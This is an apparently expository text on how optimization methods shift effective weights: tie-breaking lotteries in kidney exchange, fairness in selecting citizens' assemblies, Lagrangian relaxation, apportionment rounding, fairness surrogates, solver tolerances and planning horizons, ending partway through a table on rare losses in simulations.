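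| Average number of best plans | US, 20 participants | US, 70 participants | Canada, 20 participants | Canada, 70 participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All plans | 256 | 788,673 | 35 | 616,120 |
| Counting plans for the same patients once | 31 | 10,953 | 12 | 2,750 |
| All plans, after applying further criteria that programmes often use | 76 | 42,478 | 8 | 9,318 |

Programmes normally carry out the plan that their software returns, so each patient's chance of being selected is either 0 or 100%. In the experiments, the solver returned the same plan even when its random seed changed. Farnadi and colleagues instead drew a plan from a lottery that keeps the patients' chances as close together as possible. This lowered their measure of inequality from 15.8 to 12.1 in US pools with 70 participants. The lottery did not reduce the number of transplants, since every plan in it reaches the maximum,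 but a rule that prioritises hard-to-match patients reduced the average from 24.3 to 23.7.

The solver's plans did not obviously disadvantage hard-to-match patients as a group. In the largest US pools, the solver's plan included 46% of them on average, compared with 49% for the lottery. In pools of 40, the figures were 43% and 42%. The experiments show that patients can miss out on a transplant for no medical reason, but they don't show that the same kinds of patient miss out every time.

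Shuffling the order in which patients enter the solver randomizes who is chosen but leaves each patient's chance uncontrolled. Demeulemeester and colleagues tried this, as well as adding small random amounts to each patient's value, on pools from the same study. In almost all 50 pools with 70 pairs, the worst-off patient's chance was below 5% of the highest minimum chance that a lottery could guarantee. The same was true in 30 of the 50 pools when they drew uniformly from the best plans. Under random serial dictatorship, the worst-off patient's chance was always at least 40% of the highest possible minimum.

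Random serial dictatorship also takes little computing time. The programme puts the patients in random order and adds a bonus of 1/2 to the value of treating the first, 1/4 for the second, 1/8 for the third, and so on. The bonuses add up to less than the value of one transplant, so they cannot change the total number of transplants. Each bonus is larger than all the later ones combined, so patients earlier in the order take priority. For 70 pairs, this took 0.05 seconds on average, compared with 0.03 seconds for finding a single best plan and 1.7 seconds for the leximin lottery. With very many patients, the last bonuses become too small for the computer to distinguish, so the programme has to assign them in batches.

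Shuffling is sometimes more equal than this. When Demeulemeester and colleagues scheduled jobs on a single machine to minimize total delay, shuffling did about as well as the controlled lotteries in the larger cases. They suggest this is because a job can be a little late or very late, whereas a patient either receives a kidney or does not.

All of these lotteries treat the tied answers as equally good, but whether they are depends on what the objective includes. Two plans with the same number of transplants may differ in how urgently the patients need them. Farnadi and colleagues acknowledge that a model of a single matching round can't account for patients whose health is getting worse. If doctors would prefer one of the tied plans, the programme should add their reason to the objective before it draws lots.

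### Choosing a citizens' assembly one person at a time

A citizens' assembly is a group of randomly chosen residents who discuss a policy question and make recommendations. Two assemblies in Ireland led to the legalization of same-sex marriage and abortion. Organizers first invite thousands of people, of whom typically 2% to 5% volunteer. The volunteers form the *pool*, which is rarely representative. For example, it tends to include too many university graduates. Organizers therefore set quotas, such as 19 to 21 women on a panel of 40, and look for a panel in the pool that meets all of them. Because the quotas overlap (a young woman counts toward two), finding even one valid panel is hard in general.

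Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*, studied a heuristic that the Sortition Foundation, a British organization that recruits such panels, had been using. They call it LEGACY. It is a *greedy* method, meaning that it adds one person at a time according to what looks most urgent at that moment. For each feature f, such as "female" or "under 30", it calculates

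$$\text{need}_f = \frac{\ell_f - s_f}{r_f},$$

where ℓ_f is the lower quota, s_f is the number of people with the feature already on the panel, and r_f is the number still in the pool. LEGACY takes the feature with the greatest need and draws one person at random from those who have it. Once a feature reaches its upper quota, everyone else with that feature leaves the pool. If the method reaches a dead end, it starts again.

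Flanigan and colleagues give an example with five volunteers: Alice and Ciara are young women, Dan is a young man, Bob is an old man and Ella is an old woman. The panel needs two young people and one old person, with at least one man and one woman. At the start, the need is highest for young people (2/3, compared with 1/2 for men, 1/2 for old people and 1/3 for women), so LEGACY draws from Alice, Ciara and Dan. If it picks Alice or Ciara, the need is tied at 1/2 for men, young people and old people. The example breaks ties in favor of men, so the next draw is between Bob and Dan.

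Dan therefore has two early opportunities to join the panel, while Ella can join only when LEGACY draws from the old. Over all possible draws, Dan's chance is 83%, Bob's is 67%, Alice and Ciara each have 58%, and Ella has 33%. (The published example prints 1/2 for Dan, but the probabilities of the four panels that include him add up to 5/6.)

With larger pools, the same mechanism can exclude someone almost completely. Suppose a panel of 200 needs at least 99 women, 99 men, 99 liberals and 99 conservatives, and the pool consists of 1,000 conservative men, 999 liberal women and one conservative woman. Drawing 100 women and 100 men at random always meets the quotas and gives everyone a 10% chance. Under LEGACY, the need starts at 99/999 for liberals, 99/1,000 for women and for men, and 99/1,001 for conservatives. LEGACY therefore draws first from the liberals, then from the men, and keeps alternating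 between the two for 198 draws.

The conservative woman belongs to neither group. Her combination of features is rare, but there is one more woman than there are liberals, and one more conservative than there are men, so her two groups never come first. She can be chosen only in the last two draws, and her chance is at most 0.2%.

Using data from ten real assemblies, the researchers compared LEGACY with their own method, LEXIMIN, which makes the smallest chance of being chosen as large as possible. The LEGACY figures are 99% confidence upper bounds from simulated draws, while the LEXIMIN figures are exact.

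| Organizer | Pool | Panel | Average chance | Lowest chance under LEGACY, at most | Lowest chance under LEXIMIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sortition Foundation (a) | 312 | 35 | 11.2% | 0.32% | 6.7% |
| Sortition Foundation (b) | 250 | 20 | 8.0% | 0.17% | 4.0% |
| Sortition Foundation (c) | 161 | 44 | 27.3% | 0.15% | 8.6% |
| Sortition Foundation (d) | 404 | 40 | 9.9% | 0.11% | 4.7% |
| Sortition Foundation (e) | 1,727 | 110 | 6.4% | 0.03% | 2.6% |
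| Center for Climate Assemblies | 825 | 75 | 9.1% | 0.03% | 2.4% |
| Healthy Democracy | 239 | 30 | 12.6% | 0.09% | 5.1% |
| MASS LBP | 70 | 24 | 34.3% | 14.9% | 20.0% |
| Nexus | 342 | 170 | 49.7% | 2.24% | 32.5% |
| of by for\* | 321 | 30 | 9.3% | 0.03% | 4.7% |

In the pool of 1,727, at least one volunteer had a 0.03% chance or less of being selected, although the same quotas made it possible to give everyone at least 2.6%. The exception is the MASS LBP assembly, whose quotas ruled out relatively few panels. In the median assembly, 46% of the pool had a lower chance under LEGACY than the least likely volunteer had under LEXIMIN.

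Other organizers used similar methods. For example, the German organization IFOK filled the whole lower quota of the neediest feature before moving on. Flanigan and colleagues tested only LEGACY, the one method they found with a complete official implementation, so we don't know how unequal the other methods were.

### Who was left out

To see who had the lowest chances, Flanigan and colleagues calculated a *ratio product* for each volunteer i:

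$$\prod_{f \,\in\, \text{features of } i} \frac{\text{share of the pool with } f}{\text{share of the panel set aside for } f}.$$

If graduates make up 60% of the pool but only 30% of the panel, being a graduate contributes a factor of 2 to a person's ratio product, and three such features together give 8. In all ten assemblies, people with a high ratio product had low chances under LEGACY, and those with the highest were consistently among the least likely to be chosen. These people combined many features that were overrepresented among volunteers. But in the pool of 1,727, LEGACY and LEXIMIN represented groups defined by only two features, such as young women, about equally well.

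Even if these people volunteer more often, that cannot make up for their lower chance of being chosen from the pool. In the median assembly, the average chance was more than 100 times the lowest. To make up for that gap, someone would have to volunteer 100 times as often as the average person, which is impossible when the average volunteering rate is already 2% to 5%.

An earlier paper, *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues, 2020), examined the whole process of selecting a panel from the general population. It used data from Climate Assembly UK, whose organizers invited 30,000 households and sought a panel of 110. The researchers estimated how likely different people were to volunteer, built an artificial population of 60 million from survey data, and repeatedly simulated the process. Under the Sortition Foundation's greedy method, people's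 overall chances of being chosen ranged from less than half to 1.3 times an equal share.

The method underrepresented both the people least likely to volunteer and those most likely to. It raised the selection chances of people who combined several features associated with low participation, but not by enough to offset how rarely they volunteered. For people who combined several features associated with high participation, it lowered the chances too much. The estimates suggest that highly educated, older, urban, male and non-white people volunteered more readily, so an older, highly educated man from a city would tend to fall into the second group.

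The range is much narrower than the hundredfold gaps in the 2021 study, but the two are hard to compare. The simulation covered one assembly, left out the quota on concern about climate change, and built its population by copying 1,915 survey respondents, which limits how unusual anyone in it can be.

LEGACY did not override any stated weight, because every panel it returned met the quotas. The quotas did not cover individual chances of selection, so equality had no stated weight to compare with an effective one. A longer search would not have helped, because each successful run already ended with a valid panel. Practitioners and political theorists valued equal chances, and one theorist called them the strongest normative argument for random selection, but nobody had included them in the problem LEGACY was solving. The distribution of chances therefore depended on the order in which LEGACY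 drew people, which consistently favored some people over others, unlike an arbitrary choice between two identical power plants.

### Making the smallest chance as large as possible

LEXIMIN adds the missing goal and then optimizes it exactly. It starts from a lottery that gives each valid panel P a probability λ_P. A volunteer's chance is the sum of the probabilities of the panels that include them. The first step is to choose the lottery that makes the smallest chance x as large as possible:

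$$\max x \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{P \ni i} \lambda_P \ge x \;\text{ for every volunteer } i, \qquad \sum_P \lambda_P = 1, \qquad \lambda_P \ge 0.$$

In the five-person example, every panel includes exactly one old person, either Bob or Ella. Their chances add up to 100%, so the smaller of the two can't exceed 50%. Tossing a coin between the panels {Alice, Bob, Ciara} and {Alice, Dan, Ella} gives Bob and Ella 50% each, but it makes Alice certain of a place while Ciara and Dan have 50%. LEXIMIN fixes Bob's and Ella's chances at 50%, because raising one would lower the other, and then maximizes the smallest chance among the others. This gives Alice, Ciara and Dan 67% each.

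Real pools contain far too many valid panels to list. Fortunately, some best lottery needs only a few of them, at most about as many as there are volunteers. *Column generation* finds these panels step by step:

1. Start with a small set of valid panels and find the fairest lottery over them.
2. Work out how much it would help the smallest chance to include each volunteer in a new panel. This gives every volunteer a score, which is positive only for people who currently hold the minimum down.
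3. Use an integer programming solver to find the valid panel with the highest total score.
4. If the new panel would improve the lottery, add it and repeat. If even the best panel brings no improvement, no lottery over all valid panels can do better.

The last step proves that the result is optimal even though the program has constructed only a tiny fraction of the panels. On the ten assemblies, LEXIMIN took between one second and 67 minutes on a laptop. By June 2021, the Sortition Foundation had used it to select more than 40 panels.

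LEXIMIN controls only the low chances, which creates an incentive to lie. Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, explain that volunteers report their own features, and that someone who claims a sufficiently scarce combination can push their chance up to 100%. Minimizing the largest chance instead removes most of this incentive, but often leaves many people with no chance at all. Baharav and Flanigan propose a compromise called Goldilocks, which minimizes

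$$\frac{\text{largest chance}}{\text{average chance}} + \gamma \cdot \frac{\text{average chance}}{\text{smallest chance}}.$$

The number γ sets how much the low chances count relative to the high ones. With γ = 1, the LEXIMIN lottery for the five volunteers scores 2.31 and LEGACY scores 3.19. In most of the real assemblies tested, Goldilocks brought the smallest and largest chances close to their best possible values at the same time, although no theory guarantees that this is possible.

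### What equal chances leave open

Fixing every individual's chance of selection does not determine the lottery over panels. In the five-person example, the LEXIMIN lottery gives the panel {Bob, Ciara, Dan} a probability of 1/12. One can lower this to zero and adjust the probabilities of the other four panels so that all five individual chances stay the same, but these three people can then no longer serve together.

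de Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, point out that column generation leaves this choice to details of the implementation. Because it uses few panels, it can create strong links between people, so that some always serve together and others never do. Their answer is to maximize the *entropy* of the lottery, a standard measure of randomness:

$$H = -\sum_P \lambda_P \log \lambda_P.$$

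If the quotas are the only restriction, the maximum is the uniform lottery over all valid panels. One could run this lottery by drawing the required number of volunteers at random, checking the quotas, and starting again until they are met. That would take far too long in practice, so the researchers' program, MaxEntropy, counts the valid panels in a way that lets it sample them directly.

Like the uniform lottery in the school example, MaxEntropy favours people who appear in many valid answers. For the five volunteers, its results lie between those of the other two methods:

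| | LEGACY | MaxEntropy | LEXIMIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 58% | 60% | 67% |
| Bob | 67% | 60% | 50% |
| Ciara | 58% | 60% | 67% |
| Dan | 83% | 80% | 67% |
| Ella | 33% | 40% | 50% |

The order is the same in real data. Across 47 assemblies that all the methods could handle, the worst-off volunteer's median chance of selection was 0.1% under LEGACY, 0.8% under MaxEntropy and 5.2% under LEXIMIN. An organizer would not choose MaxEntropy to protect the worst-off volunteer.

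A second program, FairMaxEntropy, takes the individual chances from LEXIMIN or Goldilocks as given and makes the lottery as random as possible within them. It works as though each volunteer held a certain number of tickets μ_i, with the probability of a valid panel proportional to the product of its members' tickets:

$$\lambda_P \;\propto\; \prod_{i \in P} \mu_i.$$

The program repeatedly draws many panels, then gives more tickets to people who were chosen less often than intended and fewer to people who were chosen too often. In the five-person example, the most random lottery that gives each person the same chance as LEXIMIN picks {Bob, Ciara, Dan} with probability 1/12.

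To test whether the choice of lottery matters, de Azevedo and Gölz removed one category of quotas at a time, such as age, and measured how often the resulting panels still met those quotas. For many categories, column generation had no chance of producing a panel that met them. FairMaxEntropy met them more often while aiming for the same individual chances. This suggests that the problem comes from how column generation builds its lottery, not from the goal of equal chances. When FairMaxEntropy aimed for LEXIMIN's chances, its panels also contained about 10% more distinct combinations of features. The researchers suspect that the integer programs that propose new panels tend to return less diverse panels than average, but they have not shown this directly.

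The main obstacle is computation. MaxEntropy produced a panel within 20 minutes for 78 of 86 real assemblies. The others all had at least eight quota categories. When targeting LEXIMIN's chances, FairMaxEntropy returned a lottery for 48 assemblies, and for at least one of these it completed only two rounds of adjustment before time ran out. Those two rounds still raised the lowest chances noticeably compared with MaxEntropy.

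## What is lost in relaxation and rounding

A lottery can treat tied answers fairly only if they solve the problem as written. Many optimizers first solve an easier version, a *relaxation*, which drops or softens some constraints or allows fractions where the original problem needs whole numbers. They then adjust the result to fit the original problem. Either step can shift value from one term or group to another, often in a predictable direction.

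### Turning a requirement into a penalty

Suppose a town is choosing among three plans, which give benefits of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) to its north and south, respectively. The council wants to maximize the north's benefit while giving the south at least 4. The first plan gives the south too little, and the third gives the north more than the second does, so the best plan is (4, 4).

*Lagrangian relaxation* removes the requirement and puts a price λ on it instead. The solver then maximizes

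$$z_N + \lambda\,(z_S - 4), \qquad \lambda \ge 0,$$

where z_N and z_S are the benefits to the north and south. Fisher (1981), in *The Lagrangian Relaxation Method*, explains the appeal: many hard integer programs are easy problems with a small number of complicating constraints, and pricing those constraints leaves only the easy part. Grid operators once scheduled power plants this way.

| Plan | Score | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
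|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 10 − 4λ | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| (0, 10) | 6λ | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The plan (4, 4) beats (10, 0) only if the multiplier on the second value is above 1.5, and it beats (0, 10) only if that multiplier is below 0.67. No multiplier meets both conditions, so the relaxation always returns one of the extreme plans.

The relaxation still gives a valid bound. At λ = 1 the top score is 6, and no permitted plan can give the north more than that. The best permitted plan gives the north 4, so the duality gap is 2. The north would get 6 on average from a lottery that picks (10, 0) with probability 60% and (0, 10) with probability 40%. The same lottery gives the south 4 on average, but nothing in 60% of draws.

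Everett (1963), in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*, called the method "fail-safe" because any answer it finds is a true solution. That is correct in a limited sense. If a plan has the highest score for some multiplier, no plan that gives the south at least as much can give the north more. So (10, 0) is the best plan for a council that requires nothing for the south, but this council required 4.

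The plan scoring (4, 4) never wins, even though it is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no available alternative improves one term without making another worse. The scores of all Pareto optimal answers form the *Pareto front*, which here includes all three plans. On a chart with one axis for each district, plans with the same weighted total lie on a straight line, and maximizing the total moves this line outward to the last plan it can touch. Because (4, 4) lies in a dent in the front, below the line from (10, 0) to (0, 10), that last plan is always at one of the ends. Das and Dennis (1997), in *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives*, make this argument for fronts in general: changing the weights reaches every part of a front only if the front is convex, meaning that it has no dents. The lecture notes *Decision Methods and Models* call answers like (4, 4), which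 have no effective weights, *unsupported*.

Das and Dennis also found that evenly spaced weights usually give unevenly spaced answers, even on a convex front. On a quarter-circle front, for example, a small change in the weights moves the answer twice as far when the weights are nearly equal as when one of them is close to zero. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) corrects for this by estimating how fast the answer moves along the front and choosing the weights accordingly. It also describes reinforcement learning problems in which the front has no dents, because the agent can randomize its actions and the objective penalizes departures from a reference policy. When a front does have dents, weighted sums still miss the answers inside them, and *ParetoHqD* (2025) and *One Model for All* (2026) both raise this as an objection to training language models on weighted sums of rewards.

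Even when a suitable penalty exists, it can be hard to find. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, trained a classifier that had to give one class an average predicted probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed penalties spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average at 54% or less, and the other six pushed it to 75% or more. They then adjusted the penalty during training, raising it while the model violated the requirement and lowering it when the model exceeded it. With 15 of 20 adjustment speeds, the model ended on target. It reached 84% accuracy, compared with 74% for the closest fixed penalty. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a fixed penalty that worked. On a problem whose front had a dent, the adjusting penalty settled on the right answer only after they added a damping mechanism.

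Penalizing only the shortfall solves the problem for the town. The price λ also rewards the south's benefit beyond 4, which is why (0, 10) scores so well at high prices. With a penalty of c for each unit of shortfall alone, the three plans score 10 − 4c, 0 and 4, so (4, 4) scores highest whenever c is above 1.5. Ramirez and colleagues exempt penalties on violations from their criticism. However, such a penalty no longer splits into a separate amount for each project or power plant, which is often what made the relaxed problem easy.

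The relaxation loses something of value only if the requirement was real. If the council cared only about total benefit, it would be right to reject (4, 4), which scores 8 points against 10. Ramirez and colleagues accept fixed penalties for preferences of this kind but object to them for non-negotiable requirements, partly because a developer can then relax a safety rule by lowering a coefficient, which looks like routine tuning.

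### Rounding fractional answers

Another relaxation allows fractions, such as the solver's four fifths of a town project. Without further search, someone has to round the result to whole numbers. The best-studied example of such rounding is *apportionment*, the division of seats in a parliament among states or parties. A state's *quota* is its exact proportional share of the seats, which is rarely a whole number.

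Suppose three states have quotas of 7.30, 1.75 and 0.95 in a parliament of 10. Jefferson's rule divides all the quotas by a common number and rounds down, choosing the number so that the seats add up to 10. Dividing by 0.9 gives 8.11, 1.94 and 1.06, so the states get 8, 1 and 1. Hamilton's rule rounds the original quotas down to 7, 1 and 0, then gives the two remaining seats to the states with the largest fractions, 0.95 and 0.75. The result is 7, 2 and 1.

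| Quota | Seats, Jefferson | Seats per unit of quota | Seats, Hamilton | Seats per unit of quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.30 | 8 | 1.10 | 7 | 0.96 |
| 1.75 | 1 | 0.57 | 2 | 1.14 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 1.05 | 1 | 1.05 |

A sum of logarithms weighted by the quotas is largest when seats are proportional to the quotas. An eighth seat for the largest state adds ln(8/7), or 0.134, times its weight, and a second seat for the middle state adds ln 2, or 0.693, times its weight. The outcome 8, 1, 1 can therefore maximize the sum only if the largest state has at least 5.19 times the weight of the middle one. The quotas give it 4.17 times the weight, so Jefferson's rule in effect raises the largest state's relative weight by at least 24%.

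This error has a consistent direction. Rounding down costs a state about half a seat on average, whatever its size, while the common divisor returns the lost seats in proportion to size. With n states, a state with a share p of the population gains on average about

$$\frac{n\,p}{2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

seats, which is positive if it is larger than average. In the example, the largest state gains about 0.6 of a seat and the other two lose 0.24 and 0.36. The formula assumes that every fraction is equally likely, so it is only rough for very small states.

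The mathematicians Michel Balinski and H. Peyton Young showed that, of the five traditional rules that use a common divisor, Jefferson's favours large states most. Adams's, which rounds up, favours small states most, and Webster's, which uses ordinary rounding, is the unbiased one. The encyclopedia article *Seat bias* gives the probability that a state with two seats is better represented than one with four as 25% under Jefferson's rule, 50% under Webster's and 75% under Adams's. Under Jefferson's rule, dividing each state's population by the common divisor gives a number between 2 and 3 for the smaller state and between 4 and 5 for the larger. The smaller state is better represented only if the larger one's number is more than twice its own, which happens a quarter of the time.

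Young also measured the bias in US census data by comparing the average representation per person in the largest and smallest thirds of states. Only Webster's rule had a bias close to zero. Hill's rule, which the United States uses now, favoured small states by 3% to 4%. The American Mathematical Society cautions that it is difficult to settle on a single theoretical or empirical definition of bias.

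A legislature may still have reasons to choose Jefferson's rule. Balinski and Young prove in *The Jefferson Method of Apportionment* that it is the only rule with three properties: no state gets less than its quota rounded down, no state loses a seat when the legislature grows, and the priority between two states depends only on their own populations and seats.

Each rule also exactly optimizes some measure. Hamilton's minimizes the total distance between seats and quotas, which is 0.6 in the example, compared with 1.5 under Jefferson's. Jefferson's minimizes the largest number of seats per unit of quota, which is 1.10, compared with 1.14 under Hamilton's. So Jefferson's allocation of 8, 1, 1 is a distortion if the objective is to stay close to the quotas, but not if it is to limit over-representation. When an optimization model doesn't specify a measure, whoever writes the rounding step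 chooses one, perhaps without realizing it.

### Rounding by lottery

One way to avoid biased rounding is to round at random, rounding each number up with probability equal to its fractional part. But rounding each number independently would often give out too many or too few seats. *Distributions on level-sets with applications to approximation algorithms* (Srinivasan, 2001) showed how to keep the total fixed. *Dependent rounding and its applications to approximation algorithms* (Gandhi, Khuller and colleagues, 2006) extended this method to problems that match two kinds of things, such as nurses and shifts. If a fractional schedule gives a nurse three shifts in total, every rounded schedule does too.

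*Dependent rounding* takes two fractions at a time and shifts an amount from one to the other until one of them reaches 0 or 1. The direction is random, with odds that leave both expected values unchanged. In the example, the states have 7, 1 and 0 seats after rounding down, with fractions of 0.30, 0.75 and 0.95 left over. The method changes 0.30 and 0.75 to 1 and 0.05 with probability 26%, or to 0.05 and 1 with probability 74%. It then pairs the remaining 0.05 with the third state's 0.95 in the same way.

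| Seats | Probability |
|---|---|
| 7, 2, 1 | 70% |
| 8, 1, 1 | 25% |
| 8, 2, 0 | 5% |

With dependent rounding, the states receive exactly 7.30, 1.75 and 0.95 seats on average. Any term that adds up fixed amounts for each item also keeps, on average, its value from the fractional solution. Rounding therefore doesn't have to favour anyone systematically.

Randomized rounding gives much weaker guarantees for a single draw. The smallest state has a 5% chance of getting no seats, and one draw fixes the result for a parliament's full five-year term. Large groups are better protected than small ones. *Dependent Randomized Rounding via Exchange Properties of Combinatorial Structures* explains that the rounded values are negatively correlated, so their sums stay close to the expected values, much as they would if each value were rounded independently. If each of 400 items has a 50% chance of being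 selected, a group that owns them all can expect 200 to be selected, and the actual number will typically be within 10 of that. A group that owns four such items can expect two, but its chance of getting none can be as high as 6%.

Expected values are also a poor guide to terms with diminishing returns. Rounding that gives two seats or none with equal probability gives one seat on average, but a logarithmic objective assigns zero seats a value of negative infinity.

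Dependent rounding also keeps the flaws of the fractional solution. In the earlier example of a town with a budget of 10, rounding the best fractional plan (all of project A and four fifths of B) would always build A and never C, although C belongs to the best whole plan. It would also select A and B together 80% of the time, at a cost of 11, because the method fixes how many items it selects but not their cost. Speed is a lesser problem. *Dependent Rounding Speedups and Applications* (Wrona, 2024) reports that a simple implementation takes at least cubic time in the size of the network, but better ones are several orders of magnitude faster.

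### Smooth substitutes for fairness rules

Machine learning developers also relax constraints to give training algorithms a slope to follow. A classifier typically gives each person a score and accepts those who score above zero. *Demographic parity* requires the classifier to accept the same proportion of each group. That proportion has no useful slope, because it stays flat as the scores change and jumps when someone's score crosses zero. Developers therefore use a smooth substitute, called a *surrogate*. The simplest requires the groups to have the same average score.

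The trouble is that groups with equal averages can have very different acceptance rates:

| | Scores | Average | Accepted | Average after adding 2 | Accepted after adding 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 1, 1, 1, −3 | 0 | 75% | 2 | 75% |
| Group 2 | −1, −1, −1, 3 | 0 | 25% | 2 | 100% |

Both classifiers satisfy the surrogate constraint perfectly, although the first strongly favours group 1 and the second favours group 2. *Fairness-aware Classification* (2018) warned that satisfying a surrogate constraint does not guarantee that the real criterion is met. In *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020) proved that adding the same amount to every score never affects this kind of constraint, and found that several other popular surrogates could also be far from the true measure.

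Complex models made the problem worse. In an experiment with 1,000 people from a census dataset, tightening the fairness limit reduced the true difference between groups when the model was simple but had no effect when it was complex. Lohaus and colleagues explain that a complex model can satisfy the surrogate by greatly changing a few people's scores, which hardly affects how many people it accepts.

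Their own method puts a weight on a surrogate term and varies that weight, from strongly favouring one group to strongly favouring the other, until the true difference is close to zero. They prove that, under certain conditions, the true difference changes continuously with the weight, which rules out a jump like the one between (10, 0) and (0, 10).

Later work concentrated on better surrogates. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, traced much of the error to people whose scores are far from zero. They made up 7.6% of the census dataset and 5.1% of COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants. The researchers recommend a surrogate that can't exceed 1, the S-shaped function

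$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-wx}},$$

where x is the person's score and w sets the steepness. For the first pair of groups in the table, the true difference in acceptance is 50 percentage points. The surrogate gives a difference of 12 points with w = 1 and 49 points with w = 5. A very steep curve is hard to train on, because its slope is almost zero nearly everywhere. *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (2025) confirmed the benefit of steepness: with unscaled surrogates, the unfairness of the trained models was far from the limit the researchers had set, while scaling the surrogates by a factor of 50 made the two match closely.

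The older surrogates remain in use because they are convex, so an algorithm can find the exact optimum. *Accelerated Prox-Level Methods for Unknown Piecewise-Smooth Optimization II* (2026) used two of them, both without an upper limit, in tests on the COMPAS data of how quickly new algorithms converge.

Surrogates also make it harder to tell a value distortion from a wrong objective. If the surrogate counts as part of the objective, the optimizer is following it correctly, and a longer search won't fix the problem. But developers use the surrogate only because the optimizer can't handle the real criterion. An audit therefore has to compare the result with the criterion people originally wanted, not with the formula in the code.

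### Switches that are not fully off

Some softening happens inside the solver, without anyone choosing it. Suppose a company pays $100,000 to open a warehouse and can then ship goods from it. A variable y is 1 if the warehouse is open and 0 if it is closed, and x is the quantity shipped. A common way to link them is

$$x \le M y,$$

where M, the *big M*, is larger than any quantity the company might ship. If y is 0, nothing can leave the warehouse.

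Solvers accept values that are almost whole to allow for rounding errors. Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling* gives the default tolerance as 0.00001. Suppose a warehouse costs $100,000 to open, and the constraint x ≤ My lets it ship x units only if it is open (y = 1). If M is 1,000,000, then y = 0.00001 counts as zero but lets x reach 10. The company can ship 10 units from the closed warehouse, and the model adds a cost of $1 instead of $100,000.

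The error consistently favours small shipments, for which the opening cost has almost no effective weight. Minimizing cost pushes y down to x/M, and for 10 units or fewer the solver already accepts that value as zero. *Unexpected rouding errors* (2015), a thread in Gurobi's user group, shows this happening in practice. A user with a model of about 400,000 variables found a positive quantity passing through a switch that was off, and a reply explained that the tolerance allowed up to 0.045 units.

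Modellers can reduce the leak by choosing a smaller M. If the company never ships more than 1,000 units, M can be 1,000, and a closed warehouse can then ship at most 0.01 units. A tighter tolerance also helps, but according to Gurobi's documentation, "you can't avoid it entirely". The documentation suggests stating the rule directly, as "if y is 0, then x is 0", which may be more accurate but often takes longer to solve. Gurobi's *IntegralityFocus* setting makes the solver look for truly whole values, but it is off by default.

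Large multipliers cause a similar problem in the objective itself. To give safety absolute priority over comfort, a modeller might multiply safety by a large number M, add comfort, and maximize the sum. If safety is worth 1,000 points and M is 1,000,000, the total is about a billion. Gurobi's default optimality gap of 0.01% then permits a loss of 100,000 points, which could exceed comfort's entire contribution. Gurobi recommends making M as small as possible or optimizing the two terms one after the other.

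## How limited search changes what a planner cares about

A planner chooses an action by using a model of the world to predict where each action leads, which actions are possible from there, and so on, adding up the rewards and penalties along the way. The number of possible plans multiplies with every step, so planners save work by looking fewer steps ahead or by simulating only a sample of possible futures. Both shortcuts change how much some outcomes affect the planner's choice, even though the weights in the objective stay the same.

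### Consequences beyond the horizon

Suppose skipping maintenance on a factory machine brings a benefit of 10 at step 1 and a harm of 15 at step 20. With equal weights the total is −5, so the exact optimum is to do the maintenance. A planner with a *horizon* of 10 steps counts only what happens in the first 10. It counts the benefit but not the harm, so it skips the maintenance. An exact planner would do the same only if the harm had less than two thirds of its stated weight.

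A planner can also stop at random. Suppose that after each step of a simulation it continues with probability γ and otherwise stops. It then reaches step t with probability γ^(t−1), so if r_t is the reward at step t, the average total over many simulations is

$$\sum_{t \ge 1} \gamma^{\,t-1}\, r_t .$$

This is the formula for *discounting*, which multiplies a reward by γ for each step of delay. The simulations last 1/(1 − γ) steps on average.

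| Planner | Weight on the harm at step 20 | Apparent value of skipping | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks at all 20 steps | 1 | −5 | Maintain |
| Horizon of 10 steps | 0 | +10 | Skip |
| γ = 0.99 (100 steps on average) | 0.83 | −2.4 | Maintain |
| γ = 0.95 (20 steps on average) | 0.38 | +4.3 | Skip |
| γ = 0.90 (10 steps on average) | 0.14 | +8.0 | Skip |

The decision changes at a γ of about 0.979, which corresponds to looking 47 steps ahead on average. A planner can therefore look, on average, more than twice as far ahead as the harm and still accept it.

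Discounting distorts an objective only if the people who set the objective didn't intend it. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza et al., 2015) distinguishes the evaluation horizon, which is part of the problem, from the planning horizon, which is a setting of the planner. If the factory's owners care less about later harm, the discount belongs in the objective, but if a programmer lowered γ to save time, the effective weights differ from the stated ones. Terms whose effects arrive later then count for less relative to the others. If all the effects arrived with the same delay, discounting would shrink every term equally and leave their relative weights unchanged.

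The usual fix is to stop searching at some depth and add an estimate of everything that comes later. In the example, an estimate of −15 for a neglected machine would restore the right decision at any horizon. But the estimate then determines how much the future counts. *On Monte-Carlo tree search for deterministic games with alternate moves* (2017) calls the choice of such values "highly debatable" and heavily dependent on the game.

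### Rare losses that simulations miss

Suppose an action always gains 1 but also has a probability of 0.001 of losing 2,000. Its expected value is 1 − 0.001 × 2,000 = −1, so it is worse than doing nothing. A planner estimates this value by running 500 simulations of the action and averaging the results.

| Losses in 500 simulations | Probability | Estimated value | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | +1 | Take the action |
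| 1 | 30% | −3 | Do nothing |
| 2 | 8% | −7 | Do nothing |
| 3 or more | 1% | −11 or lower | Do nothing |

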